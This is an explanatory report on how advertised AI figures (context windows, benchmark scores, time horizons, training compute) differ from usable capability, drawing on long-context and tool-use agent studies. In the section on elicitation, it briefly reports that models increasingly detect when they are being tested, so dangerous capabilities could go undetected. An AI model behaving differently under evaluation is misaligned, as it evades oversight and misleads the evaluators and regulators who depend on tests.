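# Advertised and usable AI capabilities: how large the gaps are, and how forecasts and rules should allow for them

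## What headline numbers claim and what usable capability means

AI companies describe their systems with numbers, such as how much text a model can take in, what share of a test it passes, how long a task it can finish, and how much computation went into training it. Buyers use these figures to compare products, forecasters extend them into the future, and some laws impose duties based on them. A *headline number* is a figure that a developer or an outside group uses to announce or cite a capability. A person using the system for a given piece of work often gets less than the headline number indicates, and sometimes more.

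OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, the model supports "up to 1M tokens of context". A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of one, and the context window is the largest number of tokens a model accepts at once. The same announcement gives, near the bottom, results from MRCR v2, a test in which a long conversation contains the same request eight times and the model has to reproduce one particular reply. GPT-5.4 scored 97.3% when the conversation ran to between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 79.3% between 128,000 and 256,000, and 36.6% between 512,000 and a million. So the model accepts a million tokens, but anyone who filled the window and counted on getting the right passage back would often have got the wrong one.

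This example is already out of date, because OpenAI's next generation, released in September 2026, scored 96.3% on the longest inputs of the same test, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A statement about the size of a gap therefore needs to specify a date, a model and a test.

### What five common figures state

Developers publish a model's context window in launch posts and documentation. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) defines it as the number of tokens beyond which the model cannot process a request at all. This limit doesn't measure how well the model handles shorter inputs, and Anthropic warns developers in its documentation that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows. The figure can also differ between products. Anthropic lists its Claude Haiku 5.5 at a million tokens in one product and 500,000 in another. GPT-5.4's million-token window was an experimental setting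 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, where the standard window was 272,000. Simons (2026), in *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to*, reported complaints from a few paying users of Google's Gemini that it lost track of their chats far short of the advertised million tokens.

Context windows are measured in tokens. A token is roughly four characters of English, according to *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026), but models split text into tokens differently, and *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) found that models with equal advertised windows hold different lengths of text. The user's document also shares the window with the system's standing instructions, the conversation so far and often the answer. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the example of a small model with a window of 8,192 tokens. If 1,500 are set aside for the reply, 6,692 remain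 for everything else.

Tool-use scores measure *agents*, which are models that act over many steps by calling tools such as a browser, a terminal or a database. A score is the share of a test's tasks that the agent completed. Developers publish most of these scores, usually on tests that someone else designed. A buyer who sees only one score can get a misleading picture of a model, because its results can vary widely between tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 scored 98.9% on τ2-bench Telecom, where the model handles customer-service cases with a simulated customer. The same table, also under "tool use", lists 67.2% for MCP Atlas and 54.6% for Toolathlon, whose tasks include fetching students' assignments from e-mail, grading them and entering the marks in a spreadsheet.

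These tests are *benchmarks*, and so are the examinations in mathematics, science and coding on which developers, academics and independent testers report results. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) calls it a standardized test, though the article's subject, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken, if not beyond repair. A benchmark score measures how a model did on those tasks under the tester's conditions, which tend to be in the small print. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI notes that each score is the highest at any level of reasoning effort, and that its research set-up may give slightly different output from the ChatGPT that customers use.

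A *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The best-known estimates come from METR, a non-profit research group that tests AI models. A two-hour horizon at 50% means that the model succeeds about half the time on the tasks in METR's collection that take a skilled person two hours. It does not mean that the model can do any two-hour job, or that it works for two hours unattended. Summaries can easily lose these qualifications. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) stated in February that agents could "reliably complete some tasks" that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Newer models have passed that figure, but readers of any such claim still need to know which tasks it covers and what success rate counts as "reliably".

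Training compute differs from the other four because it measures what went into a model, not what the model can do. It counts the arithmetic operations the developer's computers performed in training, in units called FLOP. Developers of closed models seldom disclose this number, so outside groups, chiefly the research organisation Epoch AI, publish estimates. Some laws use training compute as a threshold for legal duties. It may be becoming a less reliable guide to ability. Bengio and colleagues observe that improvements come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it works out an answer.

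### Usable capability and its ratio to the headline

*Usable capability* is what a system delivers on a stated kind of work, at a stated success rate, under stated conditions, the most important of which are the budget and the user. A single model therefore has many usable capabilities, and the question "how good is it?" has no answer until the work, success rate and conditions are specified. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction for context windows, treating the advertised window as a limit on capacity and the usable one as something to measure on the work at hand.

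How much of a model's advertised context window is usable depends partly on the task. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) found that most of the models tested lost accuracy sharply once a chain of logical deduction went deeper than ten steps, while GPT-5.5 held up until sixteen. All the inputs were well inside the advertised windows. Two users would reasonably disagree about the same model if one asked questions about a long document that took few steps of deduction and the other asked questions about a shorter document that took many.

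The success rate a user needs depends on how much harm an error does and who catches it. A drafting tool that is right four times in five may save hours for an editor who reads every line anyway. The same rate would be far too low for a program that issues refunds.

Budget covers money, time and the number of attempts. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, in one attempt and 99.2% within four. The higher figure is useful only to someone whose budget allows four attempts and who can tell which of them worked.

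The user brings skill at giving instructions and a *harness*, the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools, memory and retries. In *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026), a model did better on one set of coding tasks in one harness than in another when its context window was small, but about equally well in both when the window was large. Two firms that license the same model may therefore be using different systems in practice.

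When the headline and the usable value share a unit, one can divide the usable value by the headline value. GPT-5.4 again serves as the example, with its million-token window and its scores on MRCR v2:

| Lowest score the user will accept | Longest inputs on which GPT-5.4 met it | Usable ÷ headline |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32,000–64,000 tokens | about 0.06 |
| 75% | 128,000–256,000 tokens | about 0.26 |
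| 50% | 256,000–512,000 tokens | about 0.51 |

The ratios are rough because OpenAI reports an average for each band of lengths and the table uses the top of the band. Still, the choice of standard alone changes the ratio by a factor of eight. The choice of test also changes it. On Graphwalks BFS, where the model traces links through a network written out as text, GPT-5.4 averaged 93.0% on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. At the 90% standard, that would make the ratio 0.13, twice the MRCR figure.

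A *discount* is the correction applied to a headline number to estimate usable capability. In the simplest case, it means multiplying the headline number by the ratio of usable to advertised capability. For someone who needs 90% on work resembling MRCR, GPT-5.4's million tokens become about 64,000. Multiplication works well for lengths and durations but is misleading for scores near the top of the scale. A fall from 98% to 86% is a ratio of 0.88, which sounds mild, but failures have risen from 2 in 100 to 14 in 100. Comparing failure rates is better for such scores. There is no such ratio for training compute, because operations and finished work have no unit in common, so the relation between them has to be estimated from earlier models.

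### Four sources of a gap

A gap can arise because the test differs from the work. Test tasks tend to come with complete instructions and an answer that a program can check, while much paid work has neither. For example, Raschka points out that finding one hidden fact in a long text is weak evidence that a model can summarise a long report or reason across several documents, though a buyer might want a long context window for those jobs. Closing this gap requires a test closer to the work, because running the same test more carefully doesn't help.

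Success can also be unreliable. A score of 96% is an average over tasks and attempts, so the model may always fail the same 4% of tasks or may fail occasionally on nearly all of them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on elementary questions, repeating each question and varying its details. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average dropped to 85.8% when they had to answer four versions of a question correctly four times each. Sixteen correct answers out of sixteen is a demanding standard, but a process that runs unattended all day has to meet a stricter one. Errors also add up within a long job. An agent that must get twenty steps right, with a 98% chance at each, will finish about two times in three if errors are independent and it can't recover from a mistake.

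A score can also be inflated, meaning higher than the model would get on fresh questions of the same kind. The usually suspected cause is *contamination*, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which lets the model recall answers it should have had to work out. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model's exposure to old flaws might have affected the result, so it built a second version from flaws of the preceding three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that version. Contamination may not explain the whole drop, because the newer flaws may be harder to exploit. But the 100% is a poor guide to how well the model exploits newly discovered flaws.

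The remaining source of the gap makes reported scores too low, because the test fails to draw out what the model can do. *Elicitation* is the effort that goes into prompts, tools, budget and tuning to get the best out of a model, and a tester who does too little of it will underestimate the model. GPT-5.4 scored 98.9% on τ2-bench Telecom at the highest reasoning setting but 64.3% with reasoning switched off, so a tester who had left it off would have missed more than a third of what the model could do on that test. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

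More than one of these can affect the same figure. A cybersecurity score might be too high because the answers were in the model's training data and too low because the tester allowed it only ten minutes, and the two errors may not be similar in size.

### Why buyers, forecasters and regulators need different corrections

Buyers can adjust for the gap most easily because they know the task, the budget and the staff. They need headline numbers only to choose which systems to try, and can then test those systems on a sample of real work. Usable capability is usually lower than the headline number, by an amount specific to the firm.

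If usable capability is a constant fraction of the headline number, it lags behind the headline but grows at the same rate. For example, if the usable value is always a quarter of the headline and the headline doubles every six months, usable capability reaches any given level one year after the headline does. Headline numbers mislead forecasters about growth when the ratio changes. On MRCR at the 90% standard, the ratio of usable to advertised context rose from about 0.06 to about 1 between March and September 2026, while the advertised window stayed near a million tokens. A forecaster who tracked only the advertised window would have seen no progress.

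Regulators concerned about misuse need to know what the most capable user could get out of a model with expert prompting, a good harness and money for many attempts. For that purpose, it would be a mistake to discount headline results as a buyer would. Attackers may need to succeed only once, so unreliability hinders them less than it hinders an ordinary customer, and a safety test with weak elicitation underestimates the risk. A regulator deciding whether an advertisement misleads the public needs to know what ordinary customers get, just as a buyer does.

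## Experiments that lengthen the input: context windows

Researchers measure how much of a context window is usable by taking a question that a model answers well from a short text, adding more text around it, and asking again. The question and the right answer stay the same, so any fall in accuracy comes from the added text. Repeating this at several lengths gives a curve of accuracy against input length. Researchers then choose a standard and read the *effective context length* off the curve, which is the longest input at which the model still meets that standard on that task.

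The best-known early test is "needle in a haystack", which the developer Greg Kamradt published in 2023. The tester plants one sentence, such as a remark about the best thing to do in San Francisco, in a long series of unrelated essays, then asks the model what the best thing to do in San Francisco is. This is too easy because the sentence stands out from the essays and the question repeats its words, so the model only has to match those words and copy the answer.

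Good scores on such tests are weak evidence of how well a model will do harder work. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on finding facts, tracking a changing situation and learning a pattern from many examples. At 128,000 tokens, the best open-weight models (those anyone can download) scored above 90% at finding facts, but often did no better than simple guessing rules on the other two kinds of task.

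Hsieh, Sun and colleagues made the planted-item test harder in *RULER* (2024). Their tasks include finding several items at once, ignoring decoys and tracing a variable through a chain of assignments. They defined a model's effective length as the longest input at which its average score beat 85.6%. That was the score of Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, on inputs of 4,000 tokens. Every model they tested had an advertised context window of at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half met the standard at that length.

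In *NoLiMa* (2025), Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues removed the words shared by the question and the sentence that answers it. For example, the text might mention that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. A model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. The score of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, a quarter of its advertised window.

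### Is it the length or the content?

Adding text to an input lengthens it but also adds content that may confuse the model. In *Context Rot* (2025), Hong, Troynikov and Huber of the database company Chroma tested 18 models and found that accuracy declined with length even on simple tasks, such as copying a string of repeated words with one different word in it. The decline was steeper when the text contained sentences that resembled the answer but were wrong. Models also answered questions about a user's past chats better from about 300 tokens of relevant excerpts than from a full history of some 113,000 tokens. That comparison is close to what chatbot users face, but it can't separate the effect of length from that of confusing content, because the full history is longer and also contains much more material that resembles the answer.

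Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to isolate the effect of input length. They used school mathematics problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU), short programming tasks (HumanEval) and their own exercise, in which the model is given the values of 50 variables and adds up three of them. They put the information needed for each problem at the start of the input and the question at the end, with essays by Paul Graham in between. In separate runs, they asked the model to recite the information and the question, and counted any deviation as a failure.

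Accuracy fell by 13.9% to 85% as the inputs grew, even though the inputs stayed well within the advertised windows. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, could recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly when the input was 30,000 tokens long, yet its accuracy on those problems was 24.2% lower than on the short versions. Much of the loss had already occurred by 7,000 tokens.

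Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with blank spaces. Llama and another small model, Mistral 7B, still lost at least 7% on every task at 30,000 tokens. When the spaces came before both the information and the question, so that nothing separated the two, the losses still reached 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. Finally, they masked the filler, which blocked the model from using any of it. The model then used the same words as in the short version, but their position numbers placed the question up to 30,000 tokens further on. Llama's score on adding three variables dropped from 97% to 47%.

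These large losses come from small models. Du and colleagues also ran the blank-space version on three commercial models. GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points and Gemini 2.0 at most 11, and Gemini improved on the mathematics problems, so the range of 13.9% to 85% doesn't describe those two models. Claude's published results show a loss of 67.6 points on the multiple-choice questions, but they deserve little weight because the rows for two of its four tasks are identical, which looks like a copying error.

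*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) also challenges the masking experiment directly. Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in texts of up to 32,000 tokens and asked small open-weight models for the code. When the filler was neutral (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence), the model that Liu tested at the longest inputs stayed between 96% and 100% correct. Masking the same filler lowered its accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens. Liu argues that masking leaves a long empty gap, which a model never encounters in training, and that this unfamiliar gap caused the drop, rather than the length of the input.

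Blank space also seems to be an unusual input for models. On multiple-choice questions, Liu found that adding about 4,000 tokens of neutral text lowered a small model's score from 59.1% to 57.5%, while the same amount of blank space lowered it to 36.0%. Du and colleagues' results with blank spaces may therefore overstate the effect of ordinary text. However, Liu reproduced their losses under masking and accepts that length may still hurt reasoning even if it does not impair retrieval.

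Liu attributes the failures to competition between passages. When the filler consisted of other sentences about secret codes, accuracy at 8,000 tokens and beyond fell to between 11% and 21%. Most of that drop came from sentences that gave a different code for the same thing. If a text gives two codes for the river and nothing in it settles which is right, a person couldn't answer reliably either, so part of this failure is due to an ambiguous question. In texts of up to about 2,000 tokens with no such contradiction, accuracy stayed at 97% or more. Liu also cites experiments that ask for the latest of several values, a question that does have a right answer. Accuracy in those experiments also falls towards zero as the number of earlier values grows, and pasting five drafts of a contract into a prompt creates much the same problem.

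These studies suggest that when models look things up, contradictory material worsens their performance more than length does. When they reason, length itself seems to have worsened performance somewhat in small models, and less in the commercial models of 2024 and early 2025.

### Proposed mechanisms

One proposed cause is that the model spreads its attention over more text. To produce each new token, a language model gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights sum to one. In a single attention unit, the weight on the relevant passage is

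$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where $s^*$ is the relevance score that the unit computes for the passage and the $s_j$ are its scores for everything else. Suppose the passage counts as one token with a score of 10, and every irrelevant token scores 0. Among 1,000 irrelevant tokens the passage gets 96% of the weight, and among 30,000 it gets 42%. To keep its share constant, the gap between the scores would have to grow by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in length.

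The same formula shows why a distractor can do so much harm. Adding one distractor passage that also scores 10 cuts the share among 1,000 irrelevant tokens from 96% to 49%, nearly as low as it would be with 30,000 tokens of neutral text.

Liu measured these weights in 126,473 trials. Depending on the model, the weight on the relevant sentence accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in errors, while input length accounted for 2% to 8%. In one model, errors were rare until the weight fell to about 0.35, below which they rose steeply. This would explain why a model can seem unaffected by added text and then fail abruptly. The evidence is correlational, since Liu did not alter the weights to see whether the errors changed.

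Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, call this "crowding" and list it among the limits that larger models cannot overcome. That seems too strong, because the formula requires the gap in scores to widen as inputs grow but does not prevent training from widening it.

Another explanation is that a model has to learn from its training texts how to use information at each distance, and large distances are rare in those texts. In *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (2024), An, Zhang and colleagues traced the shortfall in open-weight models to this scarcity. A text of 100,000 tokens contains 99,999 pairs of neighbouring tokens but only one pair that spans its whole length. About three quarters of all pairs are separated by no more than half the text's length, and only about 6% by more than three quarters of it. Distant pairs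 are rarer still in practice because many training documents are much shorter than the window.

An and colleagues found that models' effective context lengths were typically no more than half the length used in training. They then changed the position numbers when running the models, so that the models treated distant text as if it were at a distance common in training. Scores on long-text tests rose by more than 10 points for some large models, with no further training. This is better evidence than a correlation because they changed the suspected cause and scores rose.

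In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Scout with an advertised context window of 10 million tokens, far more than its competitors offered. Meta said it had trained the model on inputs of up to 256,000 tokens, about a fortieth of that length, and relied on the model's design to handle longer ones. It supported the claim with needle-in-a-haystack results and a measure of how well the model predicted successive tokens in very long code. Neither shows that Scout could reason over 10 million tokens. On Fiction.LiveBench, an independent test of understanding long stories, Scout answered well under half the questions correctly at 120,000 tokens.

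Some tasks also get harder with length because they require more steps. In one of the LEAPS tasks, the text describes cups changing places on 100 tables, and the model has to say where the balls on one table end up. A longer text has more swaps, and missing one can make all the later positions wrong. When accuracy falls on such a task, the drop combines the effects of length and extra steps, which the basic design was meant to separate.

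### How the task and the pass mark decide the answer

In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) lengthened the input for agents on 15 office tasks, such as collecting exam dates from a course website and e-mails and entering them in a spreadsheet. They kept the instructions the same but added material to read, such as more courses, announcements and e-mails. They defined length as the number of tokens an agent would have to read to see everything relevant. Each model made 75 runs at each length, and a program checked whether the final state of the spreadsheet or database was right.

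The table shows the share of successful runs for three commercial models from late 2025, and each model's effective length under two pass marks.

| Model and advertised window | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K | Effective length at 70% | Effective length at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (200K) | 96.0% | 84.0% | 84.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 32K | 64K |
| GPT-5.2 (400K) | 72.0% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 16K | 64K |
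| Gemini 3 Flash (1,050K) | 64.0% | 57.3% | 40.0% | 36.0% | 21.3% | none | 16K |

A model's effective length is the longest input in its row at which its score still meets the pass mark. With a pass mark of 70%, GPT-5.2's effective length is 16,000 tokens (4% of its window). With a pass mark of 50%, it is 64,000 tokens (16%). Claude's effective length is twice GPT-5.2's at the 70% mark and the same at the 50% mark. Gemini 3 Flash has by far the largest window but the shortest effective lengths.

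These numbers are less exact than they look. GPT-5.2's 70.7% at 16,000 tokens is 53 successes in 75 runs. One fewer success would have put it below the 70% mark and halved its effective length to 8,000 tokens. It is safer to publish the whole curve and let readers apply their own standard.

The pass mark can also be relative. NoLiMa sets it at 85% of a model's own score on short texts. With the 8,000-token scores in the table as the base, this rule gives GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash the same effective length, 16,000 tokens, because Gemini's lower starting score also lowers its pass mark. A relative mark suits someone studying the effect of length, but a buyer who needs the work done should use an absolute one.

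Paulsen (2025), in *Context Is What You Need*, reported that models fell short of their advertised windows by as much as 99%. The LOCA-bench results show shortfalls of about that size when the pass mark is high enough. Gemini 3 Flash's effective length is 98.5% below its window at a pass mark of 50%. At 70%, the model fails at the shortest length tested, so the shortfall is more than 99%. At 20%, a standard few buyers would accept, the shortfall is 88%. A 99% shortfall is therefore possible on a hard task with a strict pass mark, but it is a poor description of models in general.

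Paulsen also found that a few leading models failed with as little as 100 tokens of input. A model that fails on so short a text has failed at the task itself, so a longer window or better handling of long inputs would not help. Reporting that failure as a share of the window wrongly attributes it to length. Testers can avoid this by reporting the score on the shortest input alongside the effective length.

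The choice of task matters about as much as the pass mark. In Yen and colleagues' results, Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, had an effective length of at least 128,000 tokens for finding planted facts, with the pass mark set at 70%. That was the longest input in the comparison. At the same pass mark, its effective length was 64,000 tokens on GraphWalks, the link-tracing test, and 32,000 on a version of MRCR with four similar items to tell apart.

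*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) held synthetic inputs at 128,000 tokens and made the questions harder, instead of lengthening the input as is usual. It tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The commercial models did quite well on several basic tasks, but scores collapsed across the board as the difficulty rose.

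### Where the gap has narrowed

The gap has narrowed most in retrieving one item among several similar ones, which MRCR tests. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* lists GPT-5 at 95.2% on an easy version, with two matching requests and a length of 128,000 tokens. The nine models on that list average 52.8%.

In early 2026, scores were much lower and varied widely on inputs with eight matching requests and about a million tokens. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a blog post from March, gives 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% in the same range of lengths. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 73.8%, according to OpenAI, and GPT-6 Astra reached 96.3% in September. Astra scored 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. OpenAI's comparison gives no MRCR scores for its competitors' models, so Astra's result shows what is possible but doesn't establish how well another company's million-token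 window will work.

Models still find it harder to trace links as the input gets longer. Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 on one form of GraphWalks at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, according to the website Agentpedia's summary of a document that Anthropic published with its models in June 2026. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 85.9 to 68.1 between the same lengths. On an easier form of the test, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens.

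Mid-2026 models still showed a wide gap on tasks that require keeping track of changes. Yen and colleagues put scores from different tasks on a common scale, in standard deviations above the average of all models at all lengths. At 8,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2.07, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash both scored 2.04. At 128,000 tokens, their scores fell to 1.28, 0.82 and 0.52 respectively. At 512,000 tokens, the commercial models found planted facts almost perfectly but often did no better than a guessing rule on three of the six tracking tasks.

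Yen and colleagues set strict conditions. They told the models not to rely on code, set them to medium effort and limited their written reasoning, and many models reached the limit by stepping through the swaps one at a time. An agent with a terminal could track the cups with a short program, so the test is more informative about work that no program can easily do, such as remembering which of a client's earlier instructions have been replaced. Most models also got worse at learning patterns from examples at long lengths, which is more surprising because more examples should make that easier.

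An agent's performance depends on its harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, as well as on the model. In LOCA-bench, some failures came from stopping too soon. One agent fetched the first 100 products from a shop that stocked more than 200, found no match among them and ended the task. Other failures came from recording data wrongly, as when an agent read a machine's vibration as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46. Zeng and colleagues then let the models write code that called the tools and returned only the final result, which kept most of the intermediate text out of the context window. GPT-5.2's success rate at 128,000 tokens rose from 38.7% to 49.3%, close to its original rate at 64,000 tokens. Anthropic's own version of the technique raised Claude Opus 4.5's rate from 34.0% to 49.3%, but a ready-made agent framework from the same company lowered it from 34.0% to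 26.7%.

The evidence is divided on whether a buyer needs a long window if a harness can keep the input short. *EdgeBench* (2026) compared two versions of Claude Opus 4.8, one with a million-token window and one with a 200,000-token window, on 42 tasks that ran for 12 hours. Both versions could keep files and notes outside the window. The version with the larger window led by 5.8 points after two hours and by 4.4 at the end, a steady but small advantage for a window five times as large.

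*You don't need long context* (2026) goes further, reporting that frontier models lost little or no accuracy on a broad range of long tasks when the harness kept contexts short by frequent *compaction*, which replaces the earlier part of a session with a summary. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports contrary evidence from experiments on chains of 2 to 32 dependent steps. The odds of success fell by about a third with each doubling of the number of steps, or by about half when the harness restricted the context. Padding the context lowered success rates but hardly changed how fast they fell as steps were added, so the number of steps seems to have mattered more than the amount of text.

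The two results may be compatible, because performance depends on what a harness discards. A good summary keeps the facts that later steps need, while crude truncation may drop them. OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can leave out details, such as why an earlier fix failed. For Astra, it added an experimental feature to its coding tool that keeps notes and leaves earlier parts of the session searchable.

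Even when a model can read a million tokens without error, cost is a reason to keep inputs short. *You don't need long context* found that on leading open-weight models, tokens late in a long context can cost up to seven times as much to generate as early ones. Customers often don't see this difference because retail prices are usually a flat rate per million tokens.

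## Repeated trials of agents that use tools

Testers often compute a tool-use score from a single attempt at each task, which doesn't show whether an agent that handled a refund correctly today would do so again tomorrow. Language models pick their words partly by chance, so the same request can lead to different actions. To measure this effect, researchers run every task several times, resetting the test before each run.

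### How a tool call works and where it fails

A language model produces only text, so it needs a harness to act for it. The harness gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes. To use a tool, the model writes the tool's name and inputs in a fixed format. The harness runs the matching program and adds the result to the model's context. The model then uses another tool or replies to the user.

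*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents that make tool calls, with a second language model playing the customer. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, and the customer prefers whichever saves more money. The agent should make a single call that returns the bottle, and its reply should mention the savings from both options, $54.04 and $41.64.

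The agent can fail in several ways even on this short job. It may wrongly choose the exchange tool. It may enter the wrong number, because the bottle's record holds both a product number shared by every version of the bottle and an item number for this size and material. It may treat an error message as a success. It may break a rule by making the change before the customer confirms it. It may also go on to attempt the exchange as well, or end the chat before giving both sums.

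A program scores each run by comparing the final database with the correct one and checking the replies for the required figures. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that this misses some failures, since an agent that skipped the confirmation would still pass. The tools enforce some of the shop's rules, for example by returning an error if the payment method isn't on file. Other rules appear only in the written policy, and an agent that breaks one gets no warning.

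### Succeeding once or succeeding every time

Repeated runs can be used to measure either *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or *pass^k*, the chance that all k succeed. Pass@k suits programming, where automated tests can pick out the attempt that worked. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for work like customer service, where every attempt affects a real customer.

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, then pass@k for that task is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. Testers average these over all tasks. They don't know p, so they run each task n times, count the successes c, and compute

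$$\text{pass}^k = \text{average over tasks of } \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k runs from the n in which every run succeeded. With 6 successes in 8 runs and k = 4, 15 of the 70 possible selections contain only successes, or 21%. Raising 6/8 to the fourth power would give 32%. That shortcut overestimates pass^k on average, because a success count above the expected number raises the result more than an equally large shortfall lowers it.

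Two agents can both average 80% but differ in consistency. An erratic agent succeeds 80% of the time on every task, while a predictable agent always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest.

| | Average of single runs | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic agent | 80% | over 99.9% | 17% |
| Predictable agent | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If p is an agent's chance of success on a given task, its average score is the mean of p over all the tasks. pass^8, the chance that it succeeds in all eight of eight attempts at a task, is the mean of p^8, so it also depends on how p varies between tasks. With an average of 80%, pass^8 can be anywhere from 17%, if p is 80% on every task, to 80%, if the agent always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest. Adding more tasks to the test doesn't narrow this range if the agent attempts each one only once.

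Each customer usually asks once, so the average gives the share who get the right result. Consistency still matters because it affects what a firm can do about the failures. The firm can find out which fifth of requests the predictable agent gets wrong and send those to staff. The erratic agent may fail on any request, so someone has to check them all.

Real agents fall between these extremes. On CAR-bench, a test that publishes both measures, GPT-5.2 averaged 68% and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 67%. When a task counted only if all three runs succeeded, GPT-5.2 scored 53% and Claude scored 58%. If either agent had been equally likely to succeed on every task, it would have scored about 30% on the second measure, so most of their failures came from tasks that they failed repeatedly.

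### τ-bench and its successors

The original τ-bench had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. GPT-4o, then among the best models, completed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks in a single run. Its pass^8 in retail, the average chance of completing a task in all of eight runs, was about 25%. An agent with a 61% chance of success on every task would have scored about 2%. GPT-4o scored higher because it could do a core group of tasks nearly every time.

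Barres and colleagues released τ²-bench in June 2025. It added 114 telecom tasks in which the customer also has tools to use, as in a technical-support call (*MUA-RL*, 2025). Models have since come close to a perfect score on these tasks. The top score on *τ²-Bench Telecom*, a leaderboard run by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, is 99.1%. At that level, repetition matters much less, because even an agent that was equally likely to fail on every attempt at every task would have a pass^8 of 93%.

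The March 2026 version, τ³-bench, is much harder. In its banking tasks, the agent has to search 698 internal documents for the relevant policy, and 51 of the tools are mentioned only in those documents. A task requires 9.5 tool calls on average. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model, GPT-5.2, scored 25.5% in a single run and that no model exceeded 13.4% on pass^4.

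Shi and colleagues used language models to sort the failures into types. About 23% involved inefficient searching or unwarranted assumptions, as when a customer asked which account had the best referral bonus and the agent considered only credit cards. In about 5%, the agent did things in the wrong order. For example, one customer wanted to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects a higher limit while a dispute is pending, but many agents handled the requests in the order the customer made them. In another 4%, the agent accepted the customer's claims over the database records, for example by crediting money for disputes that the system still listed as under review.

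Scores on the banking tasks have roughly doubled since. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* puts Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. These scores are averages, so Qwen3.8 Max's pass^4 could be anywhere from 7% to 51%.

Agents' success rates also depend on the conditions of the conversation. *τ³-Bench*, an announcement by Sierra, the company that develops these tests, reports that text agents that reason before replying completed about 85% of the older retail, airline and telecom tasks. Voice agents completed 31% to 51% of tasks with clean audio, and 26% to 38% with background noise, accents and interruptions.

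In September 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the banking tasks in its overall index with AutomationBench-AA, which has 657 workflows across simulated business applications. The main score gives partial credit for each objective completed, but a workflow in which the agent breaks a business rule scores zero. GPT-6 Astra had a main score of 68.5% but completed every objective without breaking a rule in 41.6% of workflows. Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 32.1%. These lower figures are more relevant to a buyer who needs finished work. Artificial Analysis (2026) found a similar gap in July on EnterpriseOps-Gym, another test of office work, where Claude Fable 5 passed 79% of the individual checks but only 51% of whole tasks.

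### Whether reliability has kept up with accuracy

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University examined whether agents had become more dependable as they became more accurate. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4 Turbo in early 2024 to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. Each model attempted every task five times. The tasks were 165 from GAIA, a test of general assistance that includes browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because those had errors, such as wrong answer keys.

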